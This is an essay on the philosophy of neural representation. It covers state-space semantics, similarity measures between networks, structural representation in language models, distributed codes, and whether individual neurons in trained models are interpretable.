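Inside one network, a researcher can test whether two activation vectors are the same vehicle by swapping them. This does not work between networks of different sizes, because a vector of three numbers does not fit a layer of five units. Even when two layers are the same size, nothing links the first unit of one with the first unit of the other, so the same list of numbers could be one network's response to a dog and the other's response to a truck. Yet people with very different brains can both think about dogs, and it would be odd if two networks trained on the same photographs could not both represent dogs. One solution is to ignore the vectors' positions and compare how the vectors within each network relate to each other.

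### Churchland's state spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that an activation pattern gets its content from its position in state space. In his early examples, as Townsend explains, each axis stood for a property. For instance, a colour's position on three axes gave the amount of light in each of three ranges of wavelengths. Two patterns had the same content if they had the same position.

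Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who called this view state-space semantics, objected in 1992 that positions can be compared only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings. Churchland's account of when two patterns mean the same thing therefore assumed that we already know when two dimensions do.

Churchland responded by dropping the labelled axes. In his revised theory, a pattern's content depends on where it lies relative to the other patterns in its network. The average vector for each category is that category's prototype, and lines drawn between all the prototypes form a solid shape. He imagined two networks that sort faces into four families. The four prototypes might be in quite different places in the two state spaces, but if the shapes match once someone has turned one of them round, the networks represent the families in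 the same way. (Shea's clusters, described in the previous section, develop Churchland's approach.)

### Correlating the distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, turned this idea into a measurement. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record the vector that each input produces.
2. Within each network, measure the distance between every pair of vectors.
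3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose networks A and C each have two hidden units, network B has three, and all three networks process photographs of a dog, a fox and a truck.

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Fox | (3, 0) | (2, 2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Truck | (3, 4) | (6, 3, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Distance from dog to fox | 3 | 3 | 5 |
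| Distance from dog to truck | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Distance from fox to truck | 4 | 4.24 | 4 |

We can't measure the distance between A's dog pattern and B's, but we can compare their lists of distances. Subtracting the average from each list gives the vectors (−1, 1, 0) for A and (−1.75, 2.25, −0.50) for B. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 4.00, and dividing this by the product of the vectors' lengths (1.41 and 2.90) gives a correlation of 0.98. A and B therefore arrange the three photographs in nearly the same way. The correlation between A and C is −1.

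Shifting, rotating or reflecting a whole state space doesn't change the distances between patterns, and enlarging it uniformly doesn't change the correlation. Scaling up a single unit can still change the result, as it could when comparing clusters.

Networks A and C have exactly the same three points, but the fox and the truck have changed places. Their correlation is −1 only because we know which photograph produced each point. The method compares shapes whose corners are already labeled, and the labels come from the link between inputs and vectors. So it assumes correlations between vectors and the world, and measures what else two networks share.

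Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three encodings described the light a sample reflected at various wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits or as bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a catalogue that listed the colours in groups. They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights.

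Correlations between networks were above 0.87 when they used the same encoding and above 0.8 when they encoded the light differently. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with others that used the same encoding, although their hidden layers correlated only weakly with the inputs (0.23 for light and 0.33 for catalogue numbers). The starting weights and the number of hidden units therefore made little difference to how these networks arranged the colours.

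The evidence about different senses is weaker. Two of the encodings of light had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other before training, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with both, so the three were already similar. The catalogue numbers provide a harder test because their distances were almost unrelated to those in the other encodings. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on light and networks trained on catalogue numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right, but the result does not support their conclusion that individuals with different sense organs can represent the world alike.

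### Neurons are not meanings

Churchland considered the method a decisive answer to the 1992 objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that it solved a different problem. The axes of a neural space are neurons, whereas those of a semantic space are properties, and a position on a semantic axis is the degree to which a thinker takes something to have that property. Finding the same shape in two neural spaces therefore does not show that the shapes mean the same thing.

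They argue that even semantic spaces that fit together can differ in content. Suppose one person places rocks on three scales: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Another person agrees about rocks on all three but has a fourth scale, for how animate things are, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, but it is doubtful that the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

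They make a similar point about neurons. A pattern of activity in a small group of neurons might have the function of making an animal flee. If the same group, with the same internal connections, were part of a larger brain, that pattern might do something else or nothing, depending on what the group was connected to. This is a problem for any similarity class that depends only on the arrangement of vectors, because the same arrangement can have different functions in different networks.

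Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar content would be good enough, even if someone could measure the similarity. Being in a coma is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A person who wants a diamond will not settle for a good imitation. The same problem arises for networks, because if we know only that a vector means something similar to *dog*, it might mean *dog or fox*, and then applying it to a fox would not be an error.

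Churchland came to think that the axes of semantic spaces get their meanings from causal relations with the world. Fodor and Lepore ask why, if red things can give the redness axis its content, dogs cannot give the dog vector its content in the same way. Positions in the space would then be unnecessary for explaining content. But positions could still matter. Someone who knows which dots on a map stand for three towns can work out which town a fourth dot stands for from its distances to the others, without any separate link between the dot and the town. Relations could likewise extend content from a few correlated vectors to many more, even if they could not produce it on their own.

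Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues tested experimentally whether the same arrangement can occur with different contents. They examined representational similarity analysis, which descends from Laakso and Cottrell's method and is used by neuroscientists to compare brains with each other and with artificial networks. They trained networks on images with an added feature, such as a single pixel, that indicated the correct category (supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*). The networks learned to rely on this feature and failed to classify images without it.

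For some of these networks, the added features were related to each other in much the same way as the categories. When the features were present, these networks matched recordings from a visual area of macaques' brains as closely as networks trained on ordinary images did, but without the features the match was poor. A monkey's brain responding to objects and a network responding to the added features can therefore have similar arrangements of vectors, even though they respond to quite different properties.

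### Faces and colours

A high correlation across all inputs can hide differences in how networks arrange the categories. Townsend trained networks to recognise people in two collections of photographs. One collection had eight photographs of each of ten people, and the other had eleven of each of fifteen people. He then compared three sets of distances: those between all the photographs, those between the people's prototypes, and those between photographs of the same person.

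| Average correlation (first collection, second collection) | 80 hidden units | 5 to 25 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.83, 0.74 |
| Prototypes of different people | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Photographs of the same person | 0.66, 0.87 | below 0.1, 0.23 |

The smaller networks are similar by Laakso and Cottrell's original measure, but they differ almost completely in which people they represent as alike. In the first collection, 280 of the 3,160 pairs of photographs show the same person. If every network puts those 280 pairs close together and the rest far apart, the overall correlation will be high however each network arranges the different people.

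This is a serious problem for Churchland's theory. Townsend's networks identified the people in new photographs with at least 91% accuracy, so the smaller ones appear to recognise the same people even though their prototypes are arranged differently. Either they represent those people with different contents, or the arrangement of the prototypes does not determine the contents. The second option seems better, because the networks had separate groups of vectors for different people, which is all that Shea's account requires.

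Colour networks gave Churchland's view more support. Townsend trained networks to judge the hue, saturation or lightness of samples from the light the samples reflected. The networks arranged their vectors differently for each task, but consistently across networks, and the arrangements matched independent descriptions of how people judge colours. One likely reason for the difference is that colours have an order partly determined by light. Orange lies between red and yellow, but training a network only to name faces does little to make it place one person's face between two others.

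Relations between patterns can sometimes supply missing labels. Townsend describes an experiment in which Raizada and Connolly scanned the brains of six people who saw eight categories of things. They removed the labels from one person's patterns, tried all 40,320 ways of putting them back, and chose the one that best matched the average similarities in the other people's brains. This gave the correct label in 44 of 48 cases. The result shows that brains share an arrangement of patterns, but because the method needed labelled patterns from the other five people, it doesn't show that an arrangement has a meaning by itself.

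### Content from relations, as on a map

The colour results suggest a different theory of content. A map represents towns because the distances between its dots match the distances between the towns, not because a dot lights up when a town is present. This is called structural representation, in which relations between vehicles correspond to relations between the things they represent. According to Artiga (2026), part of its appeal is that some philosophers think cognitive science can do without representations, and their opponents hope that map-like processes are hard to explain without them.

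The correspondence is a function *f* that assigns a thing in the world to each vehicle. In the definition that Mallory uses, *f* is a homomorphism if, for a relation *R* between vehicles and a relation *R*′ between things,

*R*(*x*₁, *x*₂) if and only if *R*′(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

On an ordinary map with north at the top, *R* is "is above" and *R*′ is "is north of". An isomorphism also requires each vehicle to correspond to a different thing, with nothing in the relevant part of the world left over. Mallory once defined structural representation by a partial isomorphism, which need not cover every element but pairs those it does cover one to one. He now accepts the philosopher Corey Maley's argument that a homomorphism is enough. This change is sensible for neural networks because the vectors for two photographs of the same beagle can then both stand for that beagle, whereas a one-to-one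 match would require a separate content for each.

It also matters which relation the function preserves. Some encryption schemes let a computer add two numbers without decrypting them. The encrypted forms of 5 and 6 may be no closer together than those of 5 and 5,000, so a researcher who compared distances would find no sign of the number line. But the operation the computer performs on the encrypted numbers corresponds exactly to addition.

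A researcher can find correspondences like these as easily as they can get a perfect correlation by listing every vector dogs produce. If a layer has a hundred vectors and a country has a hundred towns, someone can pair them in any order and then count two vectors as related whenever their towns are neighbours. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) therefore requires, like most defenders of structural representation, that the system exploit the correspondence. He divides this requirement into two conditions.

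The first condition is causal sensitivity, meaning the relation between the vehicles must affect the system's processing. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades correspond to relations among things nearby. Nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so they represent nothing. The second condition is that the system's success at some task must depend on how good the correspondence is. Distances in a frog's state space might affect its brain's processing and also match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies.

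The rat hippocampus is the standard example of a structure that meets both conditions. Each of its place cells is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these links between cells to find a short path to a goal while the rat stands still. If the links did not match the layout of the maze, the rat would take wrong turns.

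Philosophers disagree about whether a thermometer represents temperature in the same way that a map represents a place. The height of the liquid rises with the temperature, so the order of the heights matches the order of the temperatures. Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that a map is just a more complex case of the same kind of representation. Mallory disagrees because a system can have ordered states without performing any operation on the relations between them. Shea similarly distinguishes structural representation from mere organisation. For example, if similar firing rates represent similar numbers of items, this can make a computation such as addition easier, even though no relation between firing rates represents a relation between numbers. Mallory's distinction is more useful for studying networks, because researchers who apply it have to look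 for an operation on the relations and not just for an orderly arrangement.

### Relations inside language models

Language models have a component that seems to perform such an operation. An attention head takes the vector for one token, compares it with the vectors for other tokens by multiplying them together, and uses the results to decide how much information to copy from each. Mallory argues that this makes the relations between vectors available to the rest of the model. An older kind of language model, the recurrent network, compresses the text so far into one vector and has no step that compares the vectors for different words. (An attention head transforms the vectors before it compares them, so the relation it responds to need not be the distance that a researcher would measure.)

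Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions of structural theories, as well as of informational, causal and teleosemantic ones. Williams is more cautious. He discusses a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. The distances between the resulting vectors matched the distances between the colours to a modest but statistically significant degree. But people use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the models might be exploiting a correspondence with patterns of word use, which happen to resemble the colours.

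The evidence of causal sensitivity is better for capital cities. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that models moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector in certain layers. Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" made it favour "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector is not the whole mechanism, but the same step between vectors often corresponds to the same relation between places.

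Williams proposes a test of whether the model exploits the relation between countries and capitals or one between words. The two relations may differ for Australia, since people may mention it with Sydney more often than with Canberra. A researcher could adjust a layer so that its vectors matched the real capitals more closely, then adjust it to match the word statistics instead, and see which change improved the model's performance more.

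The result depends on what counts as good performance. If Poland quietly moved its capital to Kraków, "Warsaw" would become the wrong answer to a question about the capital but remain the most likely next word. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, holds that training determines which standard applies.

Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. They found directions in two models that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then pushed the vectors for cities away from their correct positions. The models became much worse at naming the country a city was in. Williams points out that these models had learned only to predict text, so the experimenters should have measured how well the models still predicted text. They also did not compare their intervention with one that disturbed a correspondence with word statistics. The experiment is good evidence that the models use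 these directions, but weaker evidence that the directions represent places rather than patterns in what people write about places.

### Do any neural vehicles qualify?

Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that neuroscientists have not found a single structural representation in the brain. He uses four conditions from Paweł Gładziejewski:

1. The vehicle has a structure similar to that of its target.
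2. This similarity guides the system's actions towards the target.
3. It can do so even when the target is not affecting the vehicle, as a map of Tokyo can help someone in Buenos Aires plan a trip.
4. The system can detect errors in the representation.

Facchin applies them to single neurons, to maps formed by many neurons and to whole activation spaces, and concludes that none qualifies. A single neuron's response has no obvious parts to match with parts of the target. One could divide it into spikes, stretches of time or fractions of a firing rate, but no division seems better than the others. Neuroscientists do not claim that the first spike represents the left end of a bar and the second spike the part next to it.

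Morgan argues that detectors already are structural representations, for much the same reason that a thermometer seems to be one. Facchin replies that this confuses a single state with the whole range of states. The set of liquid heights in a thermometer resembles the set of temperatures, but a single height does not resemble a single temperature. He adds that a detector's states must occur at the same times as the things they detect. When an animal uses those states offline, to imagine or plan, the timing no longer matches, yet the animal may do better as a result. So the similarity cannot be what guides the animal.

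The first reply is convincing, but the second works only if timing is the relation that matters. When a person uses the thermometer's scale to reason about tomorrow's weather, the higher marks still stand for the higher temperatures. In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) answer Facchin differently, arguing that a representational system uses several correspondences at once and checks them against each other, so an inconsistency can affect what the system does. Such checking would be strong evidence of representation in a language model, but researchers would have to find the checking process as well as the correspondences.

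Facchin's distinction between a state and a range of states raises a difficulty for artificial networks. All the dots on a map exist at the same time, but a layer processing one photograph has only one activation vector. The other points in its state space are vectors it could have had. It is not obvious how a network could exploit a relation between its current vector and the others. Another part of the network might move the layer from one point to the next, as the capital-city vector seemed to do.

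### Seven days on a circle

Weekdays provide a clear test, because they have an exact structure that is not a straight line. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that several language models place the vectors for the seven days around a circle in a two-dimensional slice of state space. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, an idealised version of the arrangement puts day *k* at

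(cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)).

Neighbouring days are then 0.87 apart, including Sunday and Monday, which would be at opposite ends of a line. Moving forward *n* days means turning through *n* sevenths of a circle. Wednesday is day 2, so six days later is day 2 + 6 = 8, which is one full turn past day 1, Tuesday.

Engels and colleagues asked models to complete sentences like "Two days from Monday is", using 49 combinations of a day and a number. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, while the older GPT-2 got only 8, about as many as by guessing. GPT-2's activations for weekdays also form a circle, but the circle did not help it with this task. GPT-2 may use it for something else.

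The experimenters intervened on the two models that could do the task. They trained a probe to read a day's position on the circle from the activation vector. In a prompt asking for the day two days after Monday, they could then replace Monday's position with Thursday's and leave the "two" unchanged. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. In the early layers, changing only the position on the circle affected the answers nearly as much as replacing the layer's whole vector. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle that no prompt would normally produce, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the angle.

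These results meet the causal sensitivity condition for positions on the circle, but they are less conclusive about the relations between positions. A model that had memorised the answer to each of the 49 combinations could store the days on a circle and respond to the same interventions without performing any rotation. To rule this out, researchers would need to find the step that performs the rotation and show that the same step works for every starting day.

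Even if they found it, the circle alone could not determine that a particular point means *Monday*. If we moved every label forward by one day, so that Monday's point was labelled "Tuesday", Tuesday's "Wednesday", and so on, all the distances would stay the same and each day would still come just before the right one. Seven labellings preserve the order of the days, and the distances alone allow fourteen, because reversing the order doesn't change them. The same circle would fit the seven notes of a musical scale equally well.

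We need something outside the circle to choose between these labellings, and the obvious candidate is a lawful correlation between points and days, with one point occurring when the text mentions Monday and another when it mentions Tuesday. Relations therefore do not replace the correlation condition here, but they reduce the number of correlations we need. Once one point has its label and the direction of the circle is clear, the relations fix the other six labels.

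### Whether large models converge

Raizada and Connolly's experiment worked because different people's brains arranged the same categories in similar ways. Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that large AI models are becoming alike in this respect too. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things, and it compares photographs and sentences to different shadows of the same world.

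Their main measure compares neighbours instead of distances. For each item, such as a picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest items in each model's state space and counted how many appeared on both lists. An item whose lists share two neighbours scores 0.2. More capable vision models agreed more with each other, and more capable language models agreed more with vision models. The highest scores between language and vision models were about 0.16, which is far above the 0.01 that unrelated models would get by chance with about a thousand items, but far from full agreement.

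Other measures can give different answers. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that the field has too many of them and no agreed account of what it means for two systems to be alike. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the overall pattern of similarities between items. It can mislead when layers have many more units than there are test items. Random vectors in a very high-dimensional space are all nearly the same distance apart, so two unrelated layers can have almost the same pattern of similarities.

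Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for such effects in 2026. They shuffled the items in one model, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and recalculated the score. Repeating this many times showed how high the two models could score by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The same items were still neighbours in different models, but the distances between them did not match. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student, which holds that models are converging only on which items are neighbours.

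This weaker convergence is still evidence for the similarity condition. One network's clusters might depend on the scale of its units or on the penalty its developers chose for large weights. If many networks with different weights, sizes and training methods put the same items next to each other, those choices are unlikely to be the reason. But the result is a problem for a theory like Churchland's, which needs models to share the shape formed by distant categories, not just which items lie close together.

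Convergence is weaker evidence about content. Landau and Keren's objection, that two networks could agree because they make the same mistake, applies to neighbourhoods as much as to distances. Agreement between a vision model and a language model does rule out some explanations, because the shared neighbourhoods cannot depend only on pixels or only on words. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so dogs may appear with parks in both pictures and captions. If so, the models' agreement would not show that either one represented dogs.

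## Codes distributed over many units

Two networks can map the same photographs to neighboring points in state space even though their individual units respond quite differently. One network might have a unit that is active only for dogs, while the other has no such unit and produces a characteristic pattern for dogs across a whole layer.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart defined local and distributed codes in *Distributed Representations* (1986). A local code uses one unit for each thing it represents. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. A brain can combine the two. For example, it might have separate regions for mental images and sentence structures, with different images corresponding to different patterns of activity in the same region.

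### Broad units and exact patterns

A unit that responds to a broad range of things tells us less than one with a narrow range, but a group of broad units can be more precise than a group of narrow ones. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. Suppose that three units respond to the weight of the dog in a photograph:

| Dog's weight | Unit A (0–30 kg) | Unit B (10–40 kg) | Unit C (20–50 kg) |
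|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 kg | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–20 kg | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20–30 kg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30–40 kg | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 40–50 kg | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An active unit narrows the dog's weight only to a 30 kg range, but the three units together narrow it to a 10 kg range. A local code with three units could only divide the scale into three ranges of about 17 kg each.

If dogs from all five rows are equally common, activity in B raises the probability that a dog weighs 20–30 kg from 20% to 33%. It does the same for 10–20 kg and 30–40 kg, so B is positively correlated with all three. The pattern (1, 1, 1) raises the probability of 20–30 kg to 100%. The correlation condition therefore picks out a single row only when we apply it to the whole pattern.

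B can still have a content of its own. It is active for every dog between 10 and 40 kg and for no others, so *medium-sized dog* would be a reasonable label. Hinton and colleagues describe a distributed code in just this way, with each active unit standing for a set of items and the pattern picking out whatever the sets have in common. (The silent units matter too. Only B's silence shows that a dog with the pattern (1, 0, 0) weighs less than 10 kg.)

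The code mostly meets the similarity condition too. Patterns in neighbouring rows differ in one unit, so they give the next layer similar inputs. But the lightest dogs' pattern is closer to the heaviest dogs' pattern (a distance of √2) than to the pattern for dogs weighing 30–40 kg (√3), even though the heaviest dogs differ more from the lightest in weight. Hinton and colleagues warn that coarse coding breaks down when the units' ranges are nearly as wide as the whole scale.

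They consider crowding a more serious limitation. A photograph of two dogs weighing 15 kg and 35 kg activates all three units, just as a photograph of one 25 kg dog does. The correlation between (1, 1, 1) and a weight of 20–30 kg is therefore perfect for photographs of single dogs but unreliable for photographs of several. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a unit's range should be about as wide as the typical gap between things that are present together.

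The advantage of broad units grows with the number of quantities the code has to capture. Hinton and colleagues measure accuracy by moving an item in a straight line across the space of possibilities and counting how many different patterns it produces. The pattern changes whenever the line enters or leaves a unit's range, and the line passes through every range whose centre is within one radius of it. For *n* units with ranges of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, this gives

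accuracy ∝ *n* × *r*ᵏ⁻¹.

For one dimension, such as the dogs' weights, the exponent is zero, so widening the ranges further would not help. With six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. A local code's accuracy grows only with the *k*th root of *n*, so a million units could distinguish ten values along each of six dimensions.

A pattern can identify something exactly and still be useless to the next unit. In another of their examples, a network has to recognise that "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. Suppose it has one unit for each possible first letter and one for each possible vowel. The four strings produce four different patterns, so the set containing the patterns for "wig" and "leg" correlates perfectly with being a word. But whatever weights connect these units to a decision unit,

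total(wig) + total(leg) = total(weg) + total(lig),

because both sides add up the same four letters. If both words exceed the decision unit's threshold, at least one of the non-words must exceed it too. For that unit, the two words' patterns are not alike in any respect that separates them from the non-words, so the set fails the similarity condition. The network needs units for combinations, such as "w" followed by "i".

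### What "distributed" can mean

The philosopher Tim van Gelder complained in his thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), that researchers described such codes in many different ways and had never given a general definition of distribution. He defined it as "semantic superposition", in which several contents share the same resources. This is broader than superposition in the interpretability literature, where a network encodes more properties than it has dimensions.

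A content can be spread over many units without sharing them with other contents. For example, ten units might be active for dogs and for nothing else. A code is equipotential if each part of the vehicle carries the whole content, much as a fragment of a hologram can show the whole scene. Van Gelder's encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation* includes equipotentiality among the notions of distribution. The code for dogs' weights is spread out and shared, but it is not equipotential, because B alone cannot distinguish 15 kg from 35 kg. The same entry mentions John Haugeland's suggestion that the essence of distribution may not lie in how items correspond to resources.

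Sharing also comes in degrees. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, following van Gelder, notes that the amount of sharing depends on how one defines and measures the resources. Its example is a Hopfield network, which stores memories as stable patterns over all its units. All the memories share one set of weights, but the network can hold fewer than a fifth as many memories as it has units.

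In a 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah distinguishes composition from superposition. Suppose a layer represents four shapes in four colours. A local code uses 16 units, one for each combination of shape and colour. A compositional code uses eight, one for each shape and one for each colour, and represents a red square with two active units. Four units would be enough if each of the 16 combinations had its own arbitrary pattern of ones and zeros, but then a unit might be active for red squares, blue circles and six other combinations with nothing in common. People could call both the eight-unit and four-unit codes distributed, but the units in the compositional code have clear contents.

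Connections and activations can also differ in how many things they represent at once. While a network processes a photograph of one dog, the three weight-sensitive units represent only that dog's weight, but the connections hold everything the network has learned. Hinton and colleagues say that an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere in the network, which can only recreate it from its connections.

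Their example is a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose that three units are active for all apes and a fourth is active only for chimpanzees. Training might add 0.25 to the connection from each of these four units to an "onions" unit. The onions unit then receives a total input of 1 for chimpanzees and 0.75 for gorillas, which share the three ape units, so the network also predicts that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans do not, training lowers the weights from the shared units. The four connections together store the fact about chimpanzees, and the three shared ones also affect the network's output for every other ape.

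### An argument against beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon used this kind of storage in 1990, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, to argue that people may have no beliefs. Their argument has four steps:

1. Beliefs, as people ordinarily understand them, are separate states with contents, and each can cause actions or further beliefs independently of the others.
2. In a network with distributed storage, no separate part stores each proposition or has its own effects.
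3. If such networks are correct models of human memory, nothing in people's heads fits the ordinary understanding of beliefs.
4. So if such networks are correct models of human memory, there are no beliefs.

They illustrate what people expect of beliefs with an example in which Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he stayed at a village hotel and came home on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed and the train is not running. Either belief would be enough to conclude that the butler is lying. According to ordinary psychology, Clouseau could hold both beliefs but reach this conclusion from only one of them.

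Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a small network to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have fur" (false). It had 16 input units for the coded proposition, four hidden units and one output unit. All 68 connections could affect every answer. They argued that it made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused a particular output. They also trained a second network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". Its weights were different, and they could find no feature of the units and weights that the two networks shared as a result of both storing "dogs have fur".

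One reply is that beliefs are patterns of activation. When the network processes "dogs have fur", its hidden layer produces a specific vector that causes the output. This account works fairly well for a thought that someone is having now, but not for stored beliefs, because people go on believing that dogs have fur while they are asleep or thinking about trains. The hidden layer also produces a vector for "fish have fur", which the network rejects, so producing a vector cannot be enough for believing something.

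Clusters better explain what networks with different weights can have in common. Such networks can group their hidden vectors in the same way, as networks trained on colours did. But a cluster usually corresponds to a category. In the network of 16 propositions, the hidden vectors might form one cluster for truths and another for falsehoods, and neither would be the belief that dogs have fur. Shea says his account of clusters does not extend to conceptual representation, which beliefs seem to need.

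A belief could instead be a lasting disposition to produce the right pattern. Dispositions persist during sleep, but Ramsey, Stich and Garon object that a disposition of the whole network is not a separate cause. The 68 connections could give the network all 16 dispositions at once without any disposition acting on its own.

The best reply questions whether shared storage prevents separate effects. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel offered a counterexample in 1994 to the idea that when shared connections are active, every belief they encode must be active too. A simpler case shows how storage can be shared and separable. Let one output unit have four incoming connections, and let two propositions have the codes (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) give an output of 1 for both. These weights are the sum of

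(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25).

If we subtract the second list, the output for the second proposition falls to 0 and the output for the first stays at 1. Each connection held part of both propositions, but each proposition's contribution could be removed separately. These contributions are directions in the space of possible weights rather than places in the network.

This shows that distributed storage does not rule out separate causes, but not that any particular network has separate beliefs. The separation here is perfect because the two codes are orthogonal. The codes for "dogs have fur" and "dogs have paws" would overlap, so removing what training added for one could weaken the other. The same weights can also be divided into (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0), neither of which stores one proposition without the other, so a researcher has to justify a division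 by testing its effects. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's second step is therefore an empirical claim about particular networks, and there is now some evidence about large ones.

### Single neurons in trained models

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes distributed codes as the natural product of training. NETtalk, for instance, had one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for vowels and another for consonants, but no single unit for either. Many interpretability researchers took a similar view of later networks because individual neurons often seemed polysemantic. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

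In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had co-written the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons well known. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that a neuron responding to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron represented that shape rather than the disjunction "cat or car", and researchers had left the right property off their list of candidates.

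Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

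He also retrained InceptionV1, the image model in which almost no last-layer neurons had been easy to interpret. He improved the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories than larger versions did, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth "recursive generalization". It explains why one neuron responds to all three, but it does not establish whether the neuron represents *"iy"* or the disjunction *"iy" or "do it yourself"*, so the disjunction problem remains. The figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. For example, a neuron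 for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata warns against treating the score as precise. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the view more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the model's prediction error (loss) rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, although some were polysemantic. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which allowed another model to tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since the test might not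 distinguish a neuron for Colorado from one for American states in general. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate neurons' strong activations token by token, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neurons.

Even if most neurons have one job, a model can still use many at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is compatible with a compositional code, in which each neuron has a clear content and the model combines thousands of them, but it is far from a local code.

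*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. Each neuron in these models multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs alone would look like an odd mixture of hacking and scripture, and the existing automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

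In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure measures what neurons contribute on a particular occasion, so it does not show that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of thing. A clear contribution can also be very narrow. The John neuron's content might be *the next word is "John"*, which is about text rather than any person.

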